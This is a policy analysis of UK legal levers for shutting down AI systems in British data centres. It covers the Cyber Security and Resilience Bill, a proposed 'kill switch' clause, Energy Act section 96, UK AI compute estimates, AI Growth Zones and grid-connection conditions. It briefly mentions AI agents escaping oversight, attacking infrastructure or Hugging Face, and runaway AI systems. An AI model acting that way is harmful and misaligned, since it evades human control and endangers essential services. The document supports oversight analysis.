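The Commons completed its first round of debates on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on 16 June, and UK Parliament's page for the Bill lists a Lords version dated the following day. Peers then changed it considerably. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes 64 government amendments, including a scheme for vetting high-risk suppliers. It also reports that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Bill from the department that wrote it, which no longer exists.

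Ministers tabled another change on 19 October to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described it more narrowly, as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. On either reading, the clause is a power to obtain information. When MPs debated the Bill again in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover.

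Most of the Bill's duties will not start as soon as it passes. The government plans to phase them in and to consult on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). ComplianceHub (2026) expects little practical effect before about 2028.

### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel's new clause 12 would have let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven supporters besides Sobel. Seven were Labour MPs, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. The other four were two Conservatives, Sir Desmond Swayne and the former science minister George Freeman, as well as Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

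The powers would have existed only if Parliament had passed the Bill and ministers had then made the regulations. Ministers could have chosen not to make them, because the clause said only that regulations "may" confer the powers.

Before giving a direction, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant computer systems.
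2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

An attack on hospitals that did not affect the electricity supply could have met this test, so in that respect the clause was much wider than section 96. But "reasonable grounds to believe" would have given a court more to examine than section 96's reference to the minister's opinion, and the clause would have required the compromise to exist already.

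The definition of "used or deployed" was narrower than the campaign for the clause implied, covering an AI system only if a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or providers of essential services, could use it. That would normally exclude models still in training and agents that a developer was testing privately, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said the amendment would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, Computer Weekly reported. Under the wording, that was true only if the system was already available to users and had contributed to a compromise.

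ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also presents the clause as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. The reference to "superintelligent AI" appeared elsewhere, in a list of dangers that ministers would have had to cover in six-monthly reports to Parliament, and would not have helped them order a shutdown.

The clause's most useful requirements would have applied before any emergency. Data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line for the minister's orders and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work. Under section 96, by contrast, a minister might learn only during the emergency that a site had four supply circuits and enough diesel to run for three days.

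The clause also included safeguards that section 96 does not have:

- Within seven days of a direction, the minister would have had to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House.
- If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the minister would have had to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable.
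- The operator could have asked the High Court to vary or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation.

One weakness in the enforcement provisions was that the clause did not expressly make it an offence to refuse a shutdown. It would have been an offence to break the rules on equipment, communications and exercises, and the power to close premises depended on someone committing that offence or being about to. The regulations could probably have dealt with this by requiring operators to obey a shutdown instruction.

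In the debate recorded by Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. The Commons did not add his clause to the Bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three amendments that day. MPs rejected one of these, on a digital sovereignty strategy, by 255 votes to 77.

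### The House of Lords and the government's reply

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea in the Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called his amendment a "vital safety net". The amendment was meant to provide a democratically accountable way, used only as a last resort, to stop a runaway AI system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

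The government had rejected the proposal by 11 September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarised a BBC report, its main argument was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available elsewhere or developers abroad built another. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by a software company executive, paraphrased the government's position as "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". According to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said he understood the decision and thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and the rest of the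 infrastructure.

This is a good argument against expecting a British switch to remove a model from the world, but a weaker one against having a switch at all. If an AI system in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, stopping it there could matter even if other copies existed, because the attackers would have to move the work and might lose access to systems they had already broken into. The government's reply also does not address the consequences of having no plan. Ministers could use section 96 against some of these attacks, but they have not required data centres to prepare for a shutdown.

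The executive, whose company sells software to large organisations, objected that these organisations run thousands of connected AI services, so a shutdown could do more damage than the incident. He argued that it would be better to be able to revoke one system's passwords and cut off its network access. That is right for most incidents, but Sobel's clause would have allowed the minister to shut down either a single AI system or a whole building, and it was meant for cases where the operator could not or would not act.

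Ministers do not appear to have relied on section 96 or the Energy Act when they rejected the amendments. This is slight evidence that they did not regard electricity law as a substitute, since if they believed existing powers were enough, they would probably have said so. However, governments are often reluctant to discuss emergency powers in public.

The government's refusal has since become harder to reconcile with its position on the need to intervene. In the 1 December release, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but the release's description of the Bill did not include a power to shut anything down.

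### What these powers add to section 96

The Energy Act adds most when the danger is to electricity supplies and the data centre has its own power. If an AI system were attacking the grid from a site with two days of diesel, the minister could use section 96 to have the network operator disconnect the site within minutes. An order under the Energy Act could then make it an offence to run the generators. An owner determined to break the law could still run them, but few companies would defy the order openly. Ministers would need an Order in Council before they could make that order, so they would have to start that process at the same time as the section 96 direction.

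Part 4 of the Bill would add a national-security ground, which matters most when hackers have broken into a regulated company and the grid is not at risk. It would also let the minister give precise instructions to the computers' operators, whereas a section 96 direction cuts the power to everything on the circuit. Until Part 4 is in force, ministers facing an attack on hospitals from a British data centre would probably have to rely on the owner's cooperation, criminal investigations or new legislation. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing laws may not be enough.

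Sobel's clause would have gone further than Part 4 because it covered attacks launched from a data centre as well as attacks on one. It would also have made the owner install the means to shut the data centre down, which no power over electricity requires.

None of these measures would let ministers pause a training run only because they feared what the finished model could do. The Energy Act requires an energy reason, Part 4 requires a threat to a regulated company's systems, and new clause 12 required an AI system already in use. In September, Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill that, according to TechRadar, would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI" in Britain.

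## AI computing capacity running in Britain today

Cutting the power to British data centres can only stop AI computing that happens in Britain. The country has around 2 GW of data centre capacity. About 5% of it is in the AI clusters that analysts have counted, which are groups of chips wired together to work on the same task. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer trains its leading models in Britain.

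### From chips to megawatts

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts usually convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a method that divides the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, using the 8-bit numbers that many AI models can work with. A chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. The method ignores memory and software, which also affect how quickly a model runs.

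An H100 can perform about 4,000 trillion of these operations a second, according to Nvidia specifications used by the website *UK public-sector AI compute*. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, can perform more than 21 million trillion, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. Dividing these figures puts Isambard-AI at about 5,300 H100-equivalents.

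The power a cluster needs depends on the servers and the building as well as the chips. For 10,000 H100s, the calculation is:

1. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s, so 10,000 chips need 1,250 servers.
2. Each server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so together they draw up to 12.75 MW. This is the IT load.
3. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Engineers divide a building's total power by its IT load to get its power usage effectiveness, and HM Treasury, in *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), asks new data centres to achieve 1.3 or better. At 1.3, the site draws 16.6 MW.
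4. The owner would want some headroom, so it might ask the network operator for a 20 MW connection.

That is about 1.7 kW per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 200,000 chips and 300 MW for Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee, or 1.5 kW per chip. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips in a 5 MW facility, or 0.9 kW per chip, partly because its liquid cooling wastes less power.

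Newer chips also do more work per watt, so an H100-equivalent now needs less power than an actual H100. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips equalled more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent.

### The data centre estate

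The government counted more than 220 data centres with around 2 GW of capacity in its draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres, published in October 2026. NESO's figure for connected capacity in 2025 is also 2.0 GW, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). The House of Commons Library gave a slightly lower figure of 1.6 GW for 2024, and Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* used 1.8 GW.

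The government's 2 GW figure excludes enterprise sites, which organisations run for their own use, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). It might therefore omit a data centre that an AI developer built only for itself.

The government has not published its data on individual sites. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, compiled an independent list from company websites, trade directories and other public sources. The list has 154 data centres with just over 2.1 GW of IT load, close to the government's figure. The 93 sites below 10 MW account for only 324 MW. The only site above 100 MW is the American company Vantage's campus near Cardiff, with about 7% of the total, or roughly 150 MW.

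The sites use much less electricity than they have capacity for. Shah (2026), in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*, matched electricity meters to 242 data centres for DESNZ and found that they took 4.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) from the grid in 2024. That is an average of about 510 MW, just under a third of the 1.6 GW of capacity recorded for that year.

Estimates of electricity use based on capacity can be far too high. For 2023, NESO estimated 7.6 TWh by assuming how heavily data centres used their capacity, while Shah's meter data gave 4.1 TWh. Shah's figure may be slightly low because it omits enterprise sites and some small data centres, but these are unlikely to explain most of the difference. For 2026, NESO forecasts 5.4 TWh, an average of about 620 MW.

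### The share built for AI

No official figure shows how much of this capacity AI uses. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) says that no official data source on data centres is regularly updated, and that the sites designed for AI are "not exclusive providers" of AI computing. Legal 500 says that most of the existing estate was not built for AI, but gives no figure.

The best available estimate comes from *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, in which the data centre company TRG Datacenters added up the computing power and electrical capacity of 746 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset by country. A blog post, *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), gives figures from what appears to be the same ranking, with Britain eighth at 120,000 H100-equivalents and 99 MW. The 99 MW would be about 5% of the 2 GW estate.

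This estimate could be too high or too low. The ranking lists the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch's later figure for the whole world, so it must include unbuilt clusters. Some of Britain's 99 MW may also be unbuilt. But Epoch's dataset includes only clusters that researchers could identify, so it would miss many AI chips in ordinary cloud data centres.

### Sites with known AI hardware

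Two public machines and at least one commercial site appear to be running. Two more deployments had been announced by late 2026, but there is no public confirmation that they have started.

| Site | Operator | AI chips | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia | 5 MW | Running since July 2025 |
| Dawn, Cambridge | University of Cambridge | About 1,000 Intel | 1 to 1.5 MW (estimated) | Running |
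| Earlier Nebius capacity | Nebius | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure | Apparently running |
| Harlow, Essex | Nebius, in a Kao Data building | No confirmed figure | 22 MW | Announced June 2026 |
| Newport, south Wales | Nebius, on Vantage's campus | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure | Lease announced August 2026 |

Isambard-AI's chips are arranged in 1,362 groups of four, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Academics and companies apply to use it through the government's AI Research Resource, and the Sovereign AI Fund has extended access to start-ups. Users can train and run models on it. In July 2025 Nvidia expected it to rank 11th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the list omits many commercial AI clusters because their owners do not submit results.

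Dawn's chips are an older Intel design. The power figure in the table assumes 1 to 1.5 kW per chip, in line with Isambard-AI and Colossus. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, alongside Isambard-AI, but ARCHER2 is built mainly from ordinary processors for scientific simulation and adds little AI capacity.

Nvidia said in July 2025 that Isambard-AI had more computing power than all the other British supercomputers combined. If this holds for AI calculations, all British supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, had a total of less than about 11,000 H100-equivalents then.

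Neither university publishes its grid connection details alongside these figures, but loads of 1 to 5 MW normally connect to a distribution network. A minister should not need to cut off the universities' power, because the government pays for much of this computing and could ask either university to stop a particular job.

Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out AI chips, is the clearest commercial case. Tech.eu's *Nebius says struck deals with UK AI labs, welcomes non-compete changes* (2026) reported in October that Nebius had four data centre sites in the UK, but not how many were running. Some capacity was probably in use before this year's expansion, because ITPro's *Nvidia touts its contribution to UK sovereign AI plans* describes three new deployments as additions to what Nebius already had. Those three should reach 65 MW in 2027, enough for about 43,000 chips at Colossus's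 1.5 kW per chip, or fewer if Nebius installs newer chips that draw more power.

One of the three is the Harlow site, where Kao Data (2026) announced a ten-year agreement for 22 MW. Part of that capacity is set aside for running open AI models for customers. The campus has standby generators that burn a fuel made from vegetable oil.

The Newport lease is for space on the Vantage campus, according to ITPro's *Vantage and Nebius move first in South Wales AI Growth Zone deployment*. The campus opened in 2010, so its other tenants may have nothing to do with AI. The campus is large enough that it may take electricity directly from the transmission system.

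This list is certainly incomplete. CBRE (2026), a property company, reports that firms like Nebius are putting AI computing in London because banks and trading companies want it close by. Companies tend to announce a contract when they sign it and may say nothing when the chips go live. Announcements can also come years before any computing starts. Nscale plans a site at Loughton in Essex, but *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the grid could not yet supply enough power.

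### Britain's share of the world's AI computing

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 946 MW in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). That is nearly ten times the 99 MW estimated for all of Britain's AI clusters, about 190 times Isambard-AI's capacity, and almost twice the average power that all the data centres in Shah's study drew in 2024.

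Britain probably has around 1% of the world's AI computing. Its 120,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.8% of the global total of 15 million, and its 99 MW would be just under 1% of the 10 GW needed worldwide. The British figures, from 2025, and the global ones, from January 2026, come from different counts, so the true share could easily be half or twice this.

Wider surveys suggest that Britain's share is unlikely to be much larger. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI clusters it tracked, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports nearly the same split for March 2025, but its dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

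Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate based on customs records instead of lists of clusters, so it also counts chips in buildings that nobody has identified. By this estimate, 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined.

Electricity use also sets a rough upper limit on AI computing in Britain. NESO's forecast implies that British data centres will draw an average of 620 MW this year. If AI chips used all of it, that would be about 6% of the power needed by the world's AI chips at the start of 2026, but other kinds of computing use much of that electricity.

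### Where frontier developers train their models

According to Epoch AI, most frontier developers rent their chips from cloud companies instead of owning them. A developer's address is therefore weak evidence of where its models are trained. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, but its researchers can start a training run on chips in another country. The London start-up Ineffable Intelligence has chosen Google Cloud as its preferred supplier, according to Tech.eu, but this does not show which country its chips are in.

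Statistics on training have the same problem. In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. But the figures are grouped by the country of the organisation that made each model, so a model that an American company trained in Slough would count as American.

The size of the known sites is better evidence. Colossus had 200,000 chips by 2025, while Isambard-AI, the largest British AI machine with a confirmed chip count, has 5,448. Even the 22 MW planned at Harlow would power only about 15,000 chips at 1.5 kW each. A company training one of the world's most capable models would have little reason to use a site of that size when much larger ones are available in the United States.

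A frontier developer could in theory have a large unannounced cluster in Britain, but it would be hard to hide from researchers. At 1.5 kW per chip, 100,000 chips would need 150 MW, roughly the capacity Alexander found at the whole Vantage campus. Spreading the chips over several smaller data centres would make training harder, and the clusters would still need space in an industry with only a few dozen sites above 10 MW.

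Smaller models may be trained in Britain. Isambard-AI was built partly for training, and Nebius's British customers include young AI companies that may train models on its chips. Some leading models probably also run in British data centres to answer users' requests, because cloud companies have large sites there and some customers want their data kept in the country. Neither activity would mean that frontier models are created in Britain.

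The government appears to see Britain as dependent on computing abroad. The Data Centre Covenant says that Britain must not let its use of AI data centres become "reliant almost entirely on other countries". This is an argument for building more data centres, so it may overstate the problem, but the warning would be odd if a leading developer were already training its best models in Britain.

### What the public record leaves out

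The largest gap in the public data is for ordinary cloud data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Several of them run cloud services from Britain, but they do not publish the number of AI chips in each building. Many of Britain's cloud data centres are in and around Slough, where data centres used 1.3 TWh in 2024, an average of about 150 MW. That was 65% of the electricity the town took from the grid, but published statistics do not show how much of it was used for AI.

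It is also hard to tell who is using the chips. At Newport, Vantage owns the campus, and Nebius leases part of it and rents chips to its customers. CBRE says that the largest cloud companies have leased capacity from smaller AI cloud firms, which can add another company to the chain. An American developer could be running a model in a British building without its name appearing on a lease, planning application or electricity bill.

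No public source breaks down electricity use by customer. Shah's statistics give totals for regions and a few local authorities, and combine some regions so that readers cannot work out how much a single data centre uses. Even the underlying meter readings would not show how much each tenant of a shared building uses.

The officials advising a minister would start with more information than the public has, because Shah's team at DESNZ has already matched addresses to meters for 242 data centres. They could quickly find out how much electricity a particular building was using and which network operator supplied it. They would have to ask the companies inside whether they were training an AI model there, and for whom.

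## AI Growth Zones and the queue for grid connections

The AI clusters that analysts have counted in Britain need about 99 MW. The government wants 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, and developers already hold contracts to connect 73 GW of data centres of all kinds. Most of those projects are still only plans, so the government has started to choose which ones should connect first.

### What designation gives a site

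An AI Growth Zone is an area that the government has picked for very large data centres. The House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes the zones as places that can support more than 500 MW. By 23 November 2026 the government had designated five.

*Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a plan by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives projects in a zone priority for grid capacity. They can take over capacity from projects that leave the queue, and network companies can reserve future capacity for them at a particular connection point. Engineers from a new Connections Accelerator Service also help them find ways around delays.

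Some zones will get cheaper electricity too. Scottish wind farms sometimes produce more than the lines to the south can carry, which adds to the cost of the system. A data centre near the wind farms can use the surplus, so DSIT planned a discount from April 2027 of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. It listed no discount for Wales or Oxfordshire.

DSIT estimated that a 500 MW site could save up to £80 million a year. To save that much at the Scottish rate, the site would have to draw about 380 MW on average, so DSIT appears to expect AI data centres to run at about three-quarters of capacity. Existing data centres run at about a third of capacity.

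A national team of specialists advises councils on planning applications. In England, ministers can protect land for later expansion or take over a planning decision. English councils keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which gives them a reason to approve projects.

Designation as an AI Growth Zone does not give a site planning permission or guarantee it a grid connection. DSIT claimed its measures would cut the wait for power by up to five years but gave no connection date for any zone. It also did not restrict which AI models a site could train or require the owner to be able to shut them down.

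DSIT said it would explore letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations, which could affect how section 96 applies. If a developer handed them to a network operator, a licensed company would control the switches and the minister could direct it. If the developer kept them under a transmission licence exemption, section 96 would not cover the developer, and the minister would have to direct the transmission company further up the line.

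### The five zones

Public records do not clearly show an AI cluster running in any of the five zones in December 2026. The two public machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, are outside the zones.

Culham, in Oxfordshire, became the first zone in January 2025. The site houses the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body that researches nuclear fusion. The government planned to start with 100 MW, grow to 500 MW and bring in a private partner. Because a public body controls the site, the government could put conditions in the partner's lease as well as in its grid connection.

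The North East zone followed in September 2025. It includes a site at Blyth in Northumberland, where the American company QTS plans a campus, and Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle. Clark and colleagues put the cost of the Blyth campus at £10 billion, with up to ten data centres and 400 permanent jobs on the site.

Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission in March 2025, before the zone was created, according to europeanpowell's blog post *Zoned by the Applicants*. The blogger also reports that the £20 billion of investment announced with the zone was DSIT's estimate of the amount needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that companies had not committed the money. europeanpowell advised on the campaign report that uncovered this, but the finding comes from DSIT's own answer to a freedom of information request.

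The North Wales zone covers land on Anglesey and in Gwynedd. The government appears to have announced it before choosing an operator. Local opposition could slow building in the region. Residents are fighting plans for a 450 MW data centre on a former factory site there, and more than 26,000 people have signed a petition against the data centre, according to TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. That site may not be inside the zone.

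Vantage, the main developer in South Wales, runs a campus at Newport and plans another at Bridgend. Newport has a working grid connection and Nebius as a tenant, so the South Wales zone can probably add AI chips soonest. But filling halls at Newport would not bring power to Bridgend any earlier.

The government announced the Lanarkshire zone on 29 January 2026. The developer is DataVita, a Scottish data centre company working with CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips. In August the government announced £300 million of investment and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). TechRadar reports that in September the Scottish Parliament backed a de facto moratorium on the largest data centres. Such a vote does not cancel existing planning permission, but it could make new applications riskier.

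### Stargate UK and Loughton

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025. OpenAI planned to use 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and possibly 31,000 later, mainly to run its models in Britain for customers who want their data to stay there. Cobalt Park was one of the planned sites. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026.

At 1.5 kW per chip, the first stage's 8,000 chips would have needed 12 MW and the full project's 31,000 about 47 MW. The first stage would have had more chips than Isambard-AI, but the full project would have had less than a sixth as many as Colossus.

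Electricity prices probably count against projects like this one. Clark and colleagues cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The discount for the North East will not start before April 2027.

Nscale planned a 90 MW site at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as its main customer. At 1.5 kW per chip, that could have powered up to 60,000 chips, about eleven times as many as Isambard-AI has. Microsoft withdrew from the £2 billion project in October 2026, according to Legal 500, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. Loughton is outside the five zones, so it had no claim to the zones' priority for grid capacity.

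### The queue

Loughton is small compared with most projects waiting for a connection. Ofgem analysed the queue in its consultation of 29 July 2026 and found about 315 data centre projects, with a total of 73 GW:

| Size of connection | Projects | Total capacity | Share of data centre queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% |
| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% |
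| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% |
| 500 MW or more | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% |

The 40 largest projects average about 785 MW each. Together they would need more than two-thirds as much electricity as Great Britain used at the February peak.

Other counts are higher. In a press release the same day, Ofgem said data centres accounted for at least 80 GW. Stuart Okin, an Ofgem director, had earlier spoken of 100 GW, according to the trade publication Capacity. The consultation's figure is the most useful because Ofgem broke it down by the number and size of projects.

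The queue is long partly because joining it costs little, while land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without. Some applicants are landowners or property companies that have no customer for the computing and hope to sell the site. A developer that wants one data centre may also apply in several places in case some applications fail. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the owners of at least 9 GW of battery projects switched their connection requests from batteries to data centres.

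Ofgem's cost estimate also suggests that much of the queue will never be built. Ofgem assumes that a data centre costs £9.5 million per megawatt, so building the whole queue would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's economic output in 2025. For comparison, Ofgem cites a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

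Ofgem's proposed fee would make it expensive to hold a place in the queue without building. Developers of projects above 40 MW would have to guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accepted a connection offer, or about £119 million to £356 million for a 500 MW project. They would lose the money if they gave up and recover it once the site had power.

Developers would also have to show that they had a credible customer for the computing, had ordered the main electrical equipment and could pay for the building. A developer that failed to show this could lose its place in the queue. Ofgem plans to decide on both proposals later in 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says that NESO will reopen the queue to new applications only after the most important measures are in place.

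### The 6 GW figure

The government estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. HM Treasury says this capacity would protect the national interest by securing access to AI models and keeping Britain in the international conversation about AI. The figure appeared earlier in the government's UK Compute Roadmap, according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. The estimate is not a forecast of what companies will build.

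Sources disagree about what the 6 GW includes. HM Treasury applies the figure to AI data centres, but Clark and colleagues apply it to all data centres. Britain already has about 2 GW of data centres, mostly built for purposes other than AI, so a total of 6 GW would require another 4 GW. If the 6 GW is for AI alone, almost all of it would have to be new or converted.

As HM Treasury words it, the target is 6 GW, about 60 times the 99 MW counted so far and three-fifths of the power that all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. On Ofgem's cost assumption, 6 GW would cost £57 billion. Running at full power, it would add about 13% to February's peak demand.

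### The Data Centre Covenant

HM Treasury published the Data Centre Covenant on 28 October 2026, alongside the Budget. It offers developers government help in return for meeting five tests, which cover energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The tests are voluntary for most data centres, but a site that wants the help must be "strategic" and meet them all. The government has not yet defined "strategic".

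The security test asks data centres to provide secure computing for the NHS and other public services and to work with the National Cyber Security Centre. They should also share relevant information with the government, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog post that summarises the whole covenant. ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* adds that operators should plan with their suppliers for foreseeable disruption and join government exercises on which essential services to put first.

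These arrangements are intended to keep important computing running. The government has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, and the exercises are meant to protect hospitals and other services when capacity is short. The exercises could also help a minister who wanted to stop an AI system, because officials would learn who to call and which services would suffer. But Bot Mutiny's summary of the security test includes no duty to tell the government about training runs, and nothing about shutting down an AI system.

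HM Treasury also wants data centres to support a flexible electricity system. It says strategic sites should report each year on their participation in flexibility services, which pay customers to change their electricity use when the grid needs it. Having to report would not oblige a site to take part, and a site that did could keep its chips running on its own generators.

In return, a group of ministers chaired by the minister for AI will help strategic sites get power. The government intends to reserve capacity for them, reallocate capacity that other projects give up, and look for places with spare capacity before 2030. According to the law firm BCLP's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026), most of these measures were already government policy.

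The government could also help a strategic project take over another developer's contract for a connection before 2030. Legal 500 says neither the Covenant nor the government's response to its consultation on grid connections explains whether the first developer would have to agree or would receive compensation. The consultation response says only that the government is considering such transfers.

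A few "exceptionally strategic" projects could generate their own power temporarily while they wait for a grid connection. This could be the most important part of the Covenant for section 96, because such a site might have no grid supply to cut and no generating company that a minister could direct. The government could avoid the problem by requiring a separate, licensed company to own the generators and sell the electricity to the data centre. Bot Mutiny says permission will come with conditions on matters such as energy security, but the detailed framework does not exist yet.

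### Control through connection conditions

A connection agreement is a contract between a site's owner and a network operator, and it could contain promises that a minister cannot obtain through section 96. The owner could agree to put AI halls on separate circuits, say which customers run large clusters, and keep a contact available at all hours. The owner could also agree to switch off its generators when told to stop computing.

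The 100 MW data centre in the earlier example uses 20 MW for hospital records and the rest for AI training. With separate circuits and an agreement that covered the generators, the network operator could cut off the training halls and leave the hospital records running. The operator would not have to know which computers were running AI models during the emergency, because the owner would have agreed the layout beforehand.

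Some customers already accept connections that let the network operator reduce their supply when local lines are full. These terms are easy to justify because they help the grid, but a condition allowing ministers to stop a training run would be much harder to justify under electricity law. Ofgem's main duty is to protect consumers, and the government's new powers to prioritise projects are for managing connections. A court could find that an AI safety condition had little to do with either purpose, for the same reasons that it might quash a section 96 direction.

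The government has more freedom over help that nobody is entitled to. Stephenson Harwood says the government proposes to publish plans naming strategic projects, which NESO and the network companies must then prioritise. The UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* gives AI Growth Zones as one example of the projects that could benefit. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a project will need a sponsor, such as a government department or a mayoral authority, and will have to meet criteria that the government has yet to publish.

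Those criteria could include a plan for shutting down AI systems. A department could also make its sponsorship, or public finance, conditional on a separate contract giving the government the right to order a pause. The department would still need a legal basis for the condition, but it would not have to show an electricity emergency each time it used the contract.

Planning permission is another possible route. Legal 500 says the government's draft planning policy for data centres would turn several of the Covenant's tests into criteria for judging larger projects in England. Planning conditions normally also bind later owners of the land. But they must serve a planning purpose, so they would suit requirements about generators or electrical layout better than rules about AI models.

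All these methods work best before a site has power. A developer that needs a connection has a strong reason to accept conditions, but much less reason to renegotiate once its computers are running. Ofgem's proposed fee has the same limit, because the developer gets its money back when the site connects. Conditions would also not cover the 2 GW of existing data centres, unless their owners wanted more capacity.

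The owner who signs may be a landlord rather than the company that trains the models. It would then have to put the same promises in its leases and be able to enforce them against tenants. If the promises were too strict, an AI developer could rent chips in another country.

For a new strategic site, a good agreement could still give the government more control than a section 96 direction, because it would bind the owner, cover the generators and apply even when the grid was not at risk. A direction would remain the better tool for an attack on the grid from a site whose owner had made no commitments. The government has not proposed conditions of this kind.

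### How much could be running by 2030

We found no estimate of how much of the 73 GW will be operating by 2030. The closest evidence on progress is from DC Byte (2026), a market research company that classes 73% of UK data centre capacity as early-stage development. Many of those projects would struggle to open by 2030 if they faced a wait for power like Loughton's.

The zones alone would not meet the government's target. If all five reached 500 MW by 2030, they would together have 2.5 GW. Two of the five areas were designated only in November 2025, and one in January 2026.

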